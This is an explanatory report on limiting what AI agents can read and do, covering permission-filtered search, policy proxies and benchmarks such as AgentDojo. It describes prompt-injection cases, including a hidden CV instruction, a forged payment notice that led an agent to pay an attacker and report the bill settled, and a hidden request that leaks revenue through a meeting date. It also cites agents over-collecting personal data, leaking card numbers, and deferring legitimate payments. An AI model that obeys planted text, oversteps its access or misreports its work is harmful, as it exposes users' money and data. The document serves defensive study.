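# Limiting what AI agents can reach when they act on retrieved documents, policies and prior examples

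## What an agent can reach, and how errors turn into harm

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by repeatedly calling outside software, such as a search index, a mailbox, a code repository or a payment system. Companies now give agents work that clerks, analysts and programmers used to do, along with access to the records and systems the work requires. With this access, an agent that makes a mistake may send money to the wrong account, while a chatbot would only produce incorrect text.

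An agent's reach is everything it can read and every action it can carry out in a given deployment. Engineers can try to improve the model's decisions, or they can limit the agent's reach so that a bad decision can affect less. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues for making the agent's capability smaller, so that there is less to judge. However, limiting an agent's reach usually also limits the work it can do.

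### The agent loop

The context is the text a model reads when it chooses its next step. At the start it holds the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model uses the longer text to choose its next call. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes this as a cycle of reasoning, action and observation that repeats until the agent completes the task or meets a stopping condition.

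A hypothetical shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads orders and support tickets, consults records of past cases, and may refund up to $200 without a manager's approval. A customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived cracked. The agent fetches the ticket, uses the order number in it to fetch the order, looks up the rule on damaged goods, reads how staff settled two earlier complaints about kettles, and calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount. Each call takes its arguments from text that an earlier call retrieved. If the ticket contains the wrong order number, every later step concerns the wrong order, even though each one can look sensible.

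### Three inputs, and how each goes wrong

The refund agent relies on retrieved documents (the ticket and the order), policies (the damaged-goods rule and the $200 limit) and prior examples, which are stored records of earlier cases, runs or decisions that it reuses in a new task. Any of these can be wrong without anyone intending harm. A warehouse may be two days late in marking a parcel as delivered, so the agent refunds it as lost when the customer already has it. The $200 limit may apply to each refund without capping the number of refunds per order, so three payments of $150 on one order would all comply. A manager may once have accepted a late return because the courier was on strike. If the case record holds only the outcome, the agent has a precedent for accepting late returns but cannot tell that the strike was the reason.

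*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) lists similar problems in general terms. Manually written access policies soon become outdated when an agent's plans change with each new fact. Agents with memory can bring up sensitive data from earlier sessions, and agents can misread an ambiguous request and disclose something the user never meant to share.

Attackers can also cause errors deliberately through prompt injection, which is text in the material an agent reads that gets it to follow someone else's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the system and indirect when the attacker plants it where the system will later find it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a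 CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Databases had a comparable weakness, SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent it with queries that keep commands and data apart. David C doubts that prompt injection can ever be fixed as completely, because a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Hofer and colleagues describe the same weakness in how the input is assembled. The software joins system instructions, the user's request and tool output into a single sequence, and only markers in the text show where each begins.

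For the refund agent, the obvious place for an injection is the body of a ticket, which any customer can write. An outsider can make a ticket look like shop policy, even though few outsiders can edit the real policy. Zhang and colleagues note that attackers can also poison an agent's memory or knowledge base. The agent then reads the planted text as precedent.

The text doesn't have to look like a command, either. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a simulated banking agent pay a bill from a file. They added a notice to the file saying that the payment destination had changed, with a new account number and an amount due. The agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled. An agent can't easily tell a forged notice like this from a genuine one that is out of date. A restriction on the payment itself, for instance that refunds go only to the card that paid, covers both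 cases without anyone having to work out which one occurred.

Requests that leave more for the agent to work out are also riskier, so "refund order 5512" is safer than "clear the ticket queue". Ma and colleagues attacked an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini on simulated tasks, which they grouped by how much the request specified. Attacks succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request gave both the action and its details, in 63.9% when it gave the action but the agent had to find details such as the payee in outside text, and in 87.5% when it left the action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The last figure is imprecise because that group contains only four tasks and 24 attack cases, but the ordering recurs across models.

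### Least privilege and borrowed credentials

An operator may instruct the refund agent never to pay more than $200 without a manager's approval. But if the payment system accepts refunds of any size from that agent, the agent's reach still includes larger ones. According to Silverlock, instructions shape behaviour, but a boundary exists only in the software that carries out tool calls and in the network that carries traffic.

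Zhang and colleagues trace much of the vocabulary for such boundaries to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder on protecting information in computer systems. Least privilege means granting only the access a task needs. Complete mediation means that every access passes through the check, with no other path. Default deny means that the system blocks whatever the policy does not expressly allow. The principles depend on one another, so even a flawless check on tool calls achieves little if the agent can open its own connection to the internet. Permission filters on search apply these principles to what an agent reads, and policy gates, which check each tool call outside the model, apply them to what it does.

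The quickest way to deploy an agent is to give it an employee's login. Suppose the refund agent runs under the support manager's account, which can open every customer's address, approve a refund of any amount and perhaps edit the price list. The manager rarely does most of these things because of her training, her habits and the prospect of having to explain herself, and she would stop at a ticket that asked for something odd. Her restraint made it tolerable to give her account such broad permissions. Whoever sets up an account often has a reason to be generous, and Silverlock observes that policy owners may grant too much simply to avoid support tickets. The agent inherits the manager's permissions without her restraint, and the payment system cannot tell the two apart because it sees only a valid login.

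Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges induces it to use its own. David C regards language models as inherently confusable deputies and suggests estimating the damage by asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the same tools. Silverlock points out that an agent can read a database table and send it to an outside address before controls designed for human speed have reacted, and that a long-lived key stays usable after the task that needed it has ended.

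The models in one test showed some judgment of their own, but far too little to replace the manager's. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, with no added defence, on malicious requests that came with plausible reasons. The tests ran in GrantBox, a sandbox that connects agents to ten real tool servers with 122 tools for managing cloud infrastructure, databases and personal data. The attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose its tools step by step and 79.05% when it planned first, an average of 84.80%. The models asked for confirmation more often when a request would destroy data or disrupt infrastructure than when it would quietly corrupt a task list.

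### Counting harm and false denials

Error exposure is the harm that stays possible when the agent, its data or the rule that limits it is wrong. For a given check it can be written as a sum over the harmful actions *a* within the agent's reach:

remaining harm = Σ P(attempt at *a*) × P(check passes *a*, given an attempt) × damage of *a*

False denials, which are blocked actions that legitimate tasks needed, are recorded in a separate column. Without this count, a check that blocks everything would look perfect, because it reduces remaining harm to zero.

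An example with invented figures illustrates the two columns. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 tasks, and 1% of them, or 100, involve an attempt at a harmful action. A check that misses 5% of those attempts blocks 95 and lets 5 through. If it also wrongly blocks 3% of the 9,900 legitimate tasks, it stops another 297. An employee who reviews the 392 blocked tasks will find that about three in four were legitimate, because legitimate tasks so outnumber harmful attempts that even a modest false-denial rate accounts for most of the blocks.

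Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much damage each harmful action does. If every harmful action is a wrongful refund of $200, the check lets through $1,000 and stops $19,000, and staff spend about 50 hours handling false denials at ten minutes each. Most shops would accept that. If the agent runs on the manager's login and a wrongful refund can reach $5,000, the check lets through up to $25,000 at the same miss rate. Limiting what the agent can reach reduces the damage even if the check becomes no more accurate.

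The formula's weak point is its assumption of a constant miss rate. An attacker, unlike a stale order record, can learn from being caught and try again. According to the developer's own figures for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, attackers succeeded in 0.2% of cases with a single attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts. For the most robust model from another company, the rate within 15 attempts was 16.5%.

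### AgentDojo and what its scores mean

Much of the evidence on limiting agents comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has simulated environments in four suites: Workspace (email, calendar and files), Slack (team messages), Travel and Banking. The user's task might be to pay a bill, while the attacker's goal, called an injection task, might be to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same suite. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. Version 1.2.1, now in common use, has 949 pairs, which *SecOPD* (2026) breaks down as 560 in Workspace, 144 in Banking, 140 in Travel and 105 in Slack.

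Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, and researchers report it both with and without an attack present. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Ordinary code determines both by inspecting the environment afterwards, for example to see whether money moved, so an injection cannot affect the grading as it might if a model were the judge. In the formula's terms, attack success rate combines the chance of an attempt with the chance that the check allows it, and it counts every attack equally, however much damage it does. The drop in utility when a defence is switched on is a rough measure of false denials.

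The attacks in most published runs are fixed texts, typically a note claiming to be an important message that the agent must deal with first. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack, and asked for adaptive ones. Ma and colleagues built adaptive attacks by having a second model rewrite each injection over six rounds, seeing only how often earlier versions had worked. With the PIGuard filter protecting GPT-4o-mini, the fixed text succeeded 0.0% of the time and the rewritten texts 28.0%. A low success rate for a fixed attack therefore doesn't show that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts.

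It may also reveal little about the defence, because some models now resist the fixed attack with no defence at all. GPT-4.1 does not, with an average attack success rate of 47.0% in *Kairos* (2026), but Ma and colleagues measured 0.3% for an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 over three suites. *GRAD* (2026) recorded one success in 70 runs against DeepSeek Flash, although every injection reached the model. Any defence tested on a model this resistant starts from a score near zero. In *AgentDyn* (2026), Li, Wen and colleagues think newer models have probably trained on the common attack templates. Inaction is another possible cause. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default instructions, but the agent often put off financial actions when the request was vague, which delays legitimate payments as well as fraudulent ones.

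Stronger attackers still succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Every model was successfully attacked, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation they were attacking, which real attackers seldom can. Success rates depend on the task and the attack's point of entry as well as the model. Against GPT-5, the automated attacks of Hofer and colleagues on AgentDojo tasks succeeded about 5% of the time, while attacks in the step-by-step GrantBox runs of Zhang and colleagues succeeded 90.2% of the time. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving identical text from a tool's output to the tool's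 description raised attack success against Gemini-3-Flash from 8.8% to 74.6%.

AgentDojo's utility scores also overstate how useful agents remain under some defences. Li and colleagues count only 6 of its 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan after reading something new, so a defence that holds the agent to its first plan lowers the score only a little. They wrote 60 longer tasks that all require replanning and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a prompt to log in before paying. They tested CaMeL on these tasks, a defence that fixes the agent's program from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. With each of four models, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed none of the tasks.

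## Restricting search to documents the user may read

Many agent tasks begin with a search. Scoped retrieval restricts search results to material permitted for the current user, agent or task. This limits what the agent reads, and so what it can disclose by mistake or send to an attacker.

### Relevance and permission

Search engines for agents usually work on passages instead of whole documents. Software splits each document into chunks of a few hundred words, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages on similar subjects lie close together. The software turns each query into a vector too and returns the handful of chunks closest to it. Keyword search scores passages by the terms they share with the query, and some systems combine the two methods. With either method, a passage's score doesn't depend on who is asking.

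Suppose the shop from the earlier example keeps its returns rules, support cases and personnel files in one collection. The refund agent searches for "manager approved refund above $200" to find a precedent. The closest match could be the confidential personnel file on a manager suspected of approving refunds for friends. The search would still rank that file first, because confidentiality does not lower a document's score.

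Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap. They state the condition that a secure search has to meet:

results = { *d* in *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit }

Here *D* is the collection, *d* a document, *q* the query, *u* the user, θ the relevance threshold and P the access policy. A document must meet the relevance threshold, and the policy must allow the user to read it. Raising θ can't replace the access check, because a confidential file may be the best match in the collection.

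The condition also depends on the right value of *u*. If the refund agent searches under the support manager's login, a clerk who uses the agent can read whatever the manager can. Arceo and Narsing list this as a weakness of current systems. They also list conversations that keep earlier results in the context without checking permissions again at each turn. An employee who leaves the finance team on Tuesday could keep asking about a spreadsheet that the agent retrieved on Monday.

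### Three places for the check

The first design puts the filter inside the search. When the software indexes a document, it attaches an access label to every chunk. At query time, it looks up the user's groups and passes them to the search engine as a condition, so the engine ranks only chunks with a matching label. Database engineers call this predicate pushdown, and Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that support it, including pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus. A user who asks for five results gets the five best permitted chunks, even if many forbidden chunks would have ranked above them.

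Each label is a copy of the policy, so it becomes outdated when the policy changes. If an administrator moves a folder of 2,000 documents from "all staff" to "finance only", and each document has ten chunks, the software must rewrite 20,000 labels. Until it finishes, the search applies the old policy to some of the chunks. Labels that name groups instead of individuals reduce the work, because only the member list changes when someone joins or leaves a team. Arceo and Narsing's security guarantee excludes this problem because it requires ownership labels that never change after indexing. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that real access lists change as new users gain access and existing ones lose it.

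Keeping a separate index for each group avoids the label comparison. The software opens only the indexes for the user's groups, so a search cannot return a chunk from any other index. This works well for a company that hosts data for unrelated customers. Inside a single company, though, one document often belongs to several groups. A price list that sales, support and finance all use is stored in three indexes, and if a correction reaches only two of them, the third group's agent will keep quoting old prices.

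Deletions must also reach every copy, and even then traces can remain. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on protecting document search, describes work on vectors that software had marked as deleted but left in the index. An attacker with access to the stored vectors could recover text from them until the operator rebuilt the index. Some operators also duplicate the models and tools for each tenant (a customer or business unit that shares the system). Arceo and Narsing object that the cost then grows with the number of tenants, regardless of how much each one uses the system.

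The remaining design searches the whole collection first, then checks each result against the policy and drops the forbidden ones. It works with any search engine and can consult the live permission system, so a revoked permission takes effect at once. However, forbidden results take up places on the result list before the check removes them, which keeps lower-ranked permitted documents off the list.

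Removing documents the user may not read after the search can leave no results. If a user wants five results, the software might fetch 25 candidates to leave room for removals. When the user may read 1% of the collection, and permission is unrelated to rank, an average of 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 documents remain. The chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%, so nearly four in five searches return nothing. The software would have to fetch 500 candidates to leave five on average. In practice, more documents remain when users mostly ask about their own department's work, and fewer remain when they ask about subjects that other departments write about more.

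Arceo and Narsing measured the effect while fetching five times as many candidates as they needed. They used Recall@5, the share of the results a user should get that appear among the five returned. Recall was 1.000 in a collection of 100 chunks, 0.100 at 1,000, 0.010 at 10,000 and 0.002 at 50,000, falling in inverse proportion to the collection's size. Databases that filter inside the search had a recall of 1.000 at every size.

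No forbidden document got through at any size. But a missing document can also cause an agent to make an error. If 25 forbidden documents outrank the shop's rule on damaged kettles, the refund agent gets an empty result. This is a false denial, but nobody sees it as a refusal. Nothing in the result indicates that a rule exists, so the agent may settle the complaint without one.

Arceo and Narsing's software combines the designs. It filters during the search where the database allows it, and checks the results afterwards on every database. A second check can also catch an outdated label, but only if it uses the live permissions instead of the label.

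### Leakage with and without the filter

To test the filter, Arceo and Narsing created three synthetic tenants, called finance, engineering and legal, with 100 documents each and some overlap in subject matter. They ran 300 searches for documents the user was allowed to read and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user searching for engineering documents. A probe counted as a leak if it returned any chunk from another tenant. The filter reduced the share of probes that leaked from 98–100% to zero.

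Both figures follow almost directly from the set-up. A search for engineering documents in an unfiltered collection will return them, and a correct filter will block them. The zero therefore mainly confirms that the software, an open-source framework called OGX, works as its designers intended. It also depends on their assumptions that the login system identifies the tenant correctly and the database applies the filter correctly.

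A separate benchmark used artificial vectors that made documents from different tenants look about 95% alike. Unfiltered search leaked on 52% of queries. Filtering also raised Precision@5, the share of returned chunks that were relevant, from 0.200 to 0.433. Recall was 1.000 with and without the filter, so the precision gain came from removing other tenants' chunks, which left less irrelevant text for the model to read.

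The 90 prompt injection probes used four kinds of attack, such as telling the model to override its instructions or posing as someone in a privileged role. Without the access filter, 72 of the 90 retrieved another tenant's data when the agent loop ran on the user's side, and 56 did when it ran on the server. With the filter, none did in either case. The filter acts before the model reads anything, so even a model that completely follows an attacker's instructions cannot retrieve a forbidden document. Rewording the attack defeated the PIGuard text filter in tests by Ma and colleagues, but it does not affect the access filter, which does not examine wording.

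The filter added about 19 milliseconds to each search. About 14 of these were spent contacting the authentication server, about 5 finding the tenant's store, and less than one evaluating the policy. A call to the language model took three to seven seconds, so no user would notice the added delay.

If the agent loop runs on the user's machine, a tampered program can skip the filtered search and call an unfiltered one, which breaks complete mediation. To prevent this, Arceo and Narsing moved the whole loop to the server. This added about three seconds per request, and under heavy load the server-side version handled roughly half as many requests as the client-side one. An operator who needs the speed could keep the loop on the client and offer no unfiltered search, but tools on the user's machine would still be outside the server's control.

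### Wrong permissions and missing labels

A correct filter enforces all existing permissions, including those granted by mistake. The best-known case is Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. According to Microsoft, it shows users only company data they have permission to view, but many employees can view far more than they need. *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (Minasyan, 2025) lists the usual causes: some sites are open to everyone in the organisation, some sharing settings default to "everyone", and some files have permissions that no longer match those of their site. Microsoft counts oversharing among the most common risks organisations face when they deploy Copilot.

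These settings did less harm when people had to click through folders to find documents. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives the example of a site with sensitive personnel documents that is open to all staff. Staff may not notice for years because they have no reason to visit the site. Copilot can find such a file in response to an ordinary question, even though it gives no one new permissions.

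*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comic video in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help with her goals for the quarter and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. Brenda is fictional, but Michael Bargury, the technology chief of the security company Zenity, told John of many real cases in which agents had revealed important information to employees who should not have had access to it. Zenity has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software for policing agents, but Bargury's account fits what Microsoft writes about Copilot.

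Another Copilot exposure, in early 2026, had a different cause. Companies can label an email "confidential" and set a rule meant to stop Copilot from processing it. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported on 21 January that the rule was failing. In an advisory of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see.

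That is plausible, since the emails were the users' own. The permission filter worked, but a narrower rule about what the assistant may read failed. That rule still matters because an assistant that has summarised a confidential email may repeat its contents in a draft to somebody else. Labels may also fail to protect a document when the software works correctly. According to Microsoft, Copilot can read the sensitivity labels of the user's own organisation but not those of others. A supplier's "confidential" label may therefore have no effect once the file reaches a customer.

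Microsoft's guidance on oversharing warns that repairing permissions by revoking broad access may affect people who had come to rely on it. Some organisations have held back the assistant instead. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of security leaders by the software vendor CoreView, in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear that it would expose confidential data.

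Because labels take so much upkeep, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025), in *ARBITER*, tried having a language model read a description of the user's role and judge whether the question, and later the answer, fell within it. The test used 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, each open only to certain character classes, and 389 questions, 261 of which should have been refused. The best model was 85% accurate, compared with 91% for exact matching of labels.

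The seemingly small difference between the two systems comes almost entirely from the forbidden questions they let through. The published precision and recall figures imply that the model-based system let through about 23 of the 261 forbidden questions, and exact matching about 5. They wrongly refused similar numbers of the 128 legitimate questions, roughly 35 and 32 respectively. For files whose disclosure does serious damage, the model-based system's easier upkeep does not justify letting more forbidden questions through.

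Some information leaked even with exact matching, partly because the model that wrote the answers had already learned some of the spells in training. A search filter cannot prevent this. The same thing can happen when a company fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on internal documents. Bhatt and colleagues propose giving such a model only to people who may read every document in its training set, and Microsoft has built this rule into its Copilot Tuning product.

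### Conversations with several people

When an assistant drafts an email from one person to another, a filter that checks only the sender's permissions can let the recipient receive information he may not see. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft give an example. Bob cannot read any of Alice's files. He emails her to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message that tells the assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that number as the day of the month. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. It searches her mailbox, finds revenue of $7 million and proposes 7 May.

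Alice is allowed to see the revenue figure, so an ordinary permission filter lets it through. She reads the draft, sees what looks like a harmless date and sends it to Bob, who learns the revenue from it.

Trying to recognise Bob's instruction as malicious is unreliable, Bhatt and colleagues argue, because Alice's manager could send the same request for good reasons. They would instead check who is going to receive the answer. Their rule extends the earlier condition from one user to all of them:

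return *d* only if relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit for every participant *u*

The participants include anyone copied in on the email and, in a shared document, everyone who can open it. If a document fails the test and Alice reviews each draft, the software can ask for her explicit consent to use the document. This request also shows her that something may be wrong when the finished draft would not, because arranging a meeting is no reason to open a revenue report. If the assistant sends emails on its own, the software must leave any document that fails the test out of the context.

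Under this rule, an agent can use fewer documents as more people join. If three colleagues can each read half of a collection and their permissions are unrelated, only one-eighth of it is readable by all three. Permissions within a team overlap more than that, but outsiders' permissions hardly overlap with the team's. The customer with the cracked kettle may read the shop's published terms and her own order, but not other customers' complaints or the staff notes on damaged goods. A strict version of the rule would therefore deny the refund agent the precedents it relies on. The shop could consent in advance to the use of the staff notes, and accept that some customers will get the agent to reveal what the notes say.

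When someone joins a conversation late, the context may already hold documents they are not allowed to read. The software then has to recheck every document in the context against that person's permissions or start a new conversation.

### Narrowing access or watching for leaks

Bargury doubts that companies should put most of their effort into restricting access. In remarks to *Fortune* quoted by the news site People Matters, he compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to a game of Whac-a-Mole. Agents act on behalf of users and on users' own computers, where they find data that nobody expressly gave them. Permission systems were designed for people, who give up after enough dead ends, but agents keep trying. He would assume that agents will find sensitive data, and would concentrate on detecting when they do and reacting fast.

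A search filter covers only documents retrieved through the search. An agent that can open files on an employee's laptop can read documents without using the search, and companies generally don't know where all the downloaded copies of their spreadsheets are. Some monitoring is therefore necessary even with a filter.

However, detection has a serious weakness as a replacement for restricting access, because many disclosures are complete by the time anyone detects them. If a real Brenda reads that her job ends in February, the security team cannot make her forget it. Leaks can also be hard to recognise. Software that scans outgoing text for sensitive patterns would not flag "7 May", and Bhatt and colleagues note that such software cannot tell whether a sentence draws on a document the reader is not allowed to see.

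Liu and colleagues tested a guard that stopped a model from copying passages of its source documents word for word. The guard reduced copying to 0.0%, but an attacker who could adapt over three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. In their survey of 118 papers, adaptive attackers recovered the protected information in 38% of the studies that measured copied text and 33% of those that measured leaked personal details, but in only 4% of those that measured blocked access. The first two groups contain only 14 studies in total, and very few studies of any kind used adaptive attackers, so the exact percentages mean little. The lower rate for blocked access still makes sense, because a model cannot reveal the contents of a document that never reached its context.

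Administrators can also restrict a whole site at once, rather than working file by file as the comparison with Whac-a-Mole implies. Minasyan describes one setting that limits a site to a named list of people, regardless of the permissions on its files, and another that keeps a site out of Copilot's reach while its owners sort out the details. Microsoft's suggested pilot opens at most 100 popular, low-risk sites to a small group of users, which comes close to denying access by default.

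The same tools include a weekly monitoring scan for overshared files on the organisation's 100 most active sites. A forgotten site is unlikely to be among them and would need a separate scan. A company can both restrict access and monitor, and Bargury himself recommends several layers of defence. Restricting access to sites that are open to all staff is the better place to start, because a single setting can protect thousands of files and leaves less to monitor.

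### False and malicious documents

A permission filter checks whether a user may read a document, not whether the document is true. Every employee may be entitled to read a returns rule that is two years out of date. The refund agent has to read customers' tickets, so a ticket containing an injection passes the filter like any other. The zero that Arceo and Narsing report for their injection probes means that the search returned no documents from another tenant. An agent can still follow a planted instruction while using only its own tenant's data. Permitted documents may also contain more than the task requires, such as a home address on an order, and removing those details takes a separate step.

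*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats planted documents and unauthorised reading as separate problems with separate defences. An attacker who wants to plant a false document must be able to add text to the collection, but may not need to read anything in it. In the PoisonedRAG attack, for example, the attacker writes passages that rank highly for a chosen question and steer the model towards the attacker's answer. Later attacks use fluent text that resembles the rest of the collection, which makes it hard for defences to detect.

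Researchers have studied attacks that plant material in a collection much more than ways to keep that material out. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 42 involved planting material before the search. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers dealt mainly with protecting the collection itself, for instance by checking a document's source before admitting it.

Access labels can help a little here if they also record who may edit a document. When the refund agent looks up a rule, the search could be limited to documents that only the shop's policy team can edit, so that it would not return a customer's ticket as shop policy. This would not protect against the policy team's own mistakes, and the agent would still have to read the ticket to learn what the customer wants.

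## Removing records and fields from what tools return

Suppose a customer opens a support ticket to report a cracked kettle and adds that the courier left the parcel with her neighbour, Mr Osei, at 14 Mill Lane. In the notes field, an employee has pasted the password for the courier's website. The refund agent needs this ticket, so a permission filter on search is right to return it. But the permission covers the whole record, so the neighbour's address and the password enter the agent's context along with the complaint.

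Staff leave passwords in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. According to figures from the security company GitGuardian, reported by The Hacker News (2026), 28% of leaks of passwords and keys in 2025 began in such tools rather than in source code.

### How much agents collect

*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 62 tasks as assistant to a fictional user, Emma, with access to her email, calendar, contacts and files. When Emma asked the assistant to tell her manager she was ill, it also came across her fertility appointments in the calendar. The final message disclosed something inappropriate in 24–40% of tasks, depending on the model. The range rose to 82–94% when every exchange between Emma, the agent and the tools was counted. Much of the increase came from tools that returned more than the task required, and some came from Emma's own instructions.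 A language model judged these exchanges by a strict standard. It found violations in 92% of GPT-4.1's tasks, while keyword matching found them in 61%.

Agents also request more data than they need. In one case in *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an agent needed two laboratory values. It could request those two fields by name, or use an asterisk to request every field, which would also return the patient's national identity number and home address. Across 1,182 cases of various kinds, the share in which a model collected personal data it didn't need ranged from 6.77% for the small Llama-3.2-3B to 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models that completed more tasks generally collected more of this data. A privacy instruction in the prompt helped, but the rate stayed above half its original level for each of the five models that received it.

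Once an agent holds the extra data, it may pass them on. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to email a payment date and amount to an auditor, and the agent also sent the card number and security code. Software can remove unneeded data from outgoing messages. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) found needless private data in 81–88% of three models' tool calls, and rewriting the arguments cut the privacy cost by 81–92% while leaving every call valid for its task. Removing unneeded data before the agent reads them protects more.

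### One exchange, from call to context

Since instructions can't enforce such limits, software outside the agent has to. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with investment accounts. A gateway outside the agent, rather than the model, fills in the client's number from the agent's credential.

Several of the same engineers, at the data company Redpanda, extended this idea to the whole exchange between agent and tool. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) call the result Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). OBPE runs in a proxy, a program between the agent and the backend system that holds the data.

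Suppose the refund agent requests up to 500 tickets that mention kettles. The platform attaches the agent's identity to the call, outside the arguments the model writes, so the agent can't pose as another agent. A connector written for this ticket system translates the call into typed parts: the agent's identity, the action (list tickets), the search word "kettle" and the limit of 500. The proxy checks these parts against its policies and permits the call, denies it or holds it for approval.

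If the proxy permits the call, it narrows the query before sending it on. It might add the condition that the tickets belong to the kitchen team, and lower the limit to 100. When the ticket system returns its records, the proxy drops any that the policy forbids, in case the system ignored the added condition. It does this while the records are still whole, because the rule may depend on a field that the agent may not see. It then strips forbidden fields, such as the staff notes that contain the courier password. Within the remaining fields it masks values, either completely or by pattern, so that a 16-digit number in the complaint text becomes a placeholder. Last, it cleans up the material around the records, such as error messages and page markers. Only the remainder enters the context:

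context receives = clean(mask(strip(filter(response to the narrowed query))))

Mr Osei's address would probably still reach the agent despite all of this, because it is in the complaint text, which the agent has to read. A pattern that recognises "14 Mill Lane" may miss "the green door opposite the church". Millstone and colleagues therefore describe pattern masking as best effort. They make a firmer promise only for a field the proxy strips or masks completely, whose value is absent from that response.

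The proxy can also remove fields from what the agent writes. If the refund agent tries to close a ticket and change its priority in one update, a write guard can remove the priority field and let the rest through.

### The owner's ceiling

Two policies apply to each call. The data owner, here the head of customer service, writes one that sets the most any agent may get from the ticket system. The team that built the refund agent may add a policy for that agent, which can only narrow the owner's grant. The proxy combines them part by part:

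query = owner's condition AND agent's condition  
limit = the smaller of the two limits  
fields = those that appear on both lists

Suppose the owner allows 500 tickets with order number, item, price, delivery date and postcode. In their policy, the builders request 100 tickets with order number, item, price, delivery date and card number. The agent gets 100 tickets with the four fields on both lists. The builders cannot obtain the card number by listing it, because the owner never allowed it.

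Millstone and colleagues prove that the order of the rules does not affect what the agent receives and that adding a restriction never gives it more. This holds because adding a condition, taking the smaller limit or keeping only shared fields can never enlarge the result. The proof does not cover new permit rules, which can let more records through because a record needs to match only one permit within a policy.

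The guarantee also depends on conditions outside the policies, including complete mediation, default deny and a reliable agent identity. An agent that could drop its identity would escape its own policy and be limited only by the owner's ceiling. If the proxy removes a field from an update, the backend must keep the stored value instead of blanking it. Held calls need a trustworthy approval process, but the released prototype has none and can never send a held call on.

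A proxy that adds a filter to an agent's query must put brackets around the agent's part or refuse the call. If the agent searches for "kettle OR toaster" and the proxy appends "AND team = kitchen" without adding brackets, many databases will apply the team condition only to the toaster tickets, and the agent will receive every team's kettle tickets.

Each connector also needs an accurate description of the fields a tool returns, and most tools don't supply one. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers declared the structure of their output. For the rest, somebody has to write the description and keep it current. As with search permissions, a grant made by mistake still takes effect. If the head of customer service lists the staff notes by mistake, every agent without a narrower policy can read the courier password.

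### What the experiment measured

Millstone and colleagues tested the prototype on simulated versions of Jira, which tracks issues in projects, and ServiceNow, which runs service desks. They ran each of 71 tasks three times with each of 17 combinations of model and safeguard, for a total of 3,621 trials. The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. In 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker who could rephrase a request for up to 15 turns.

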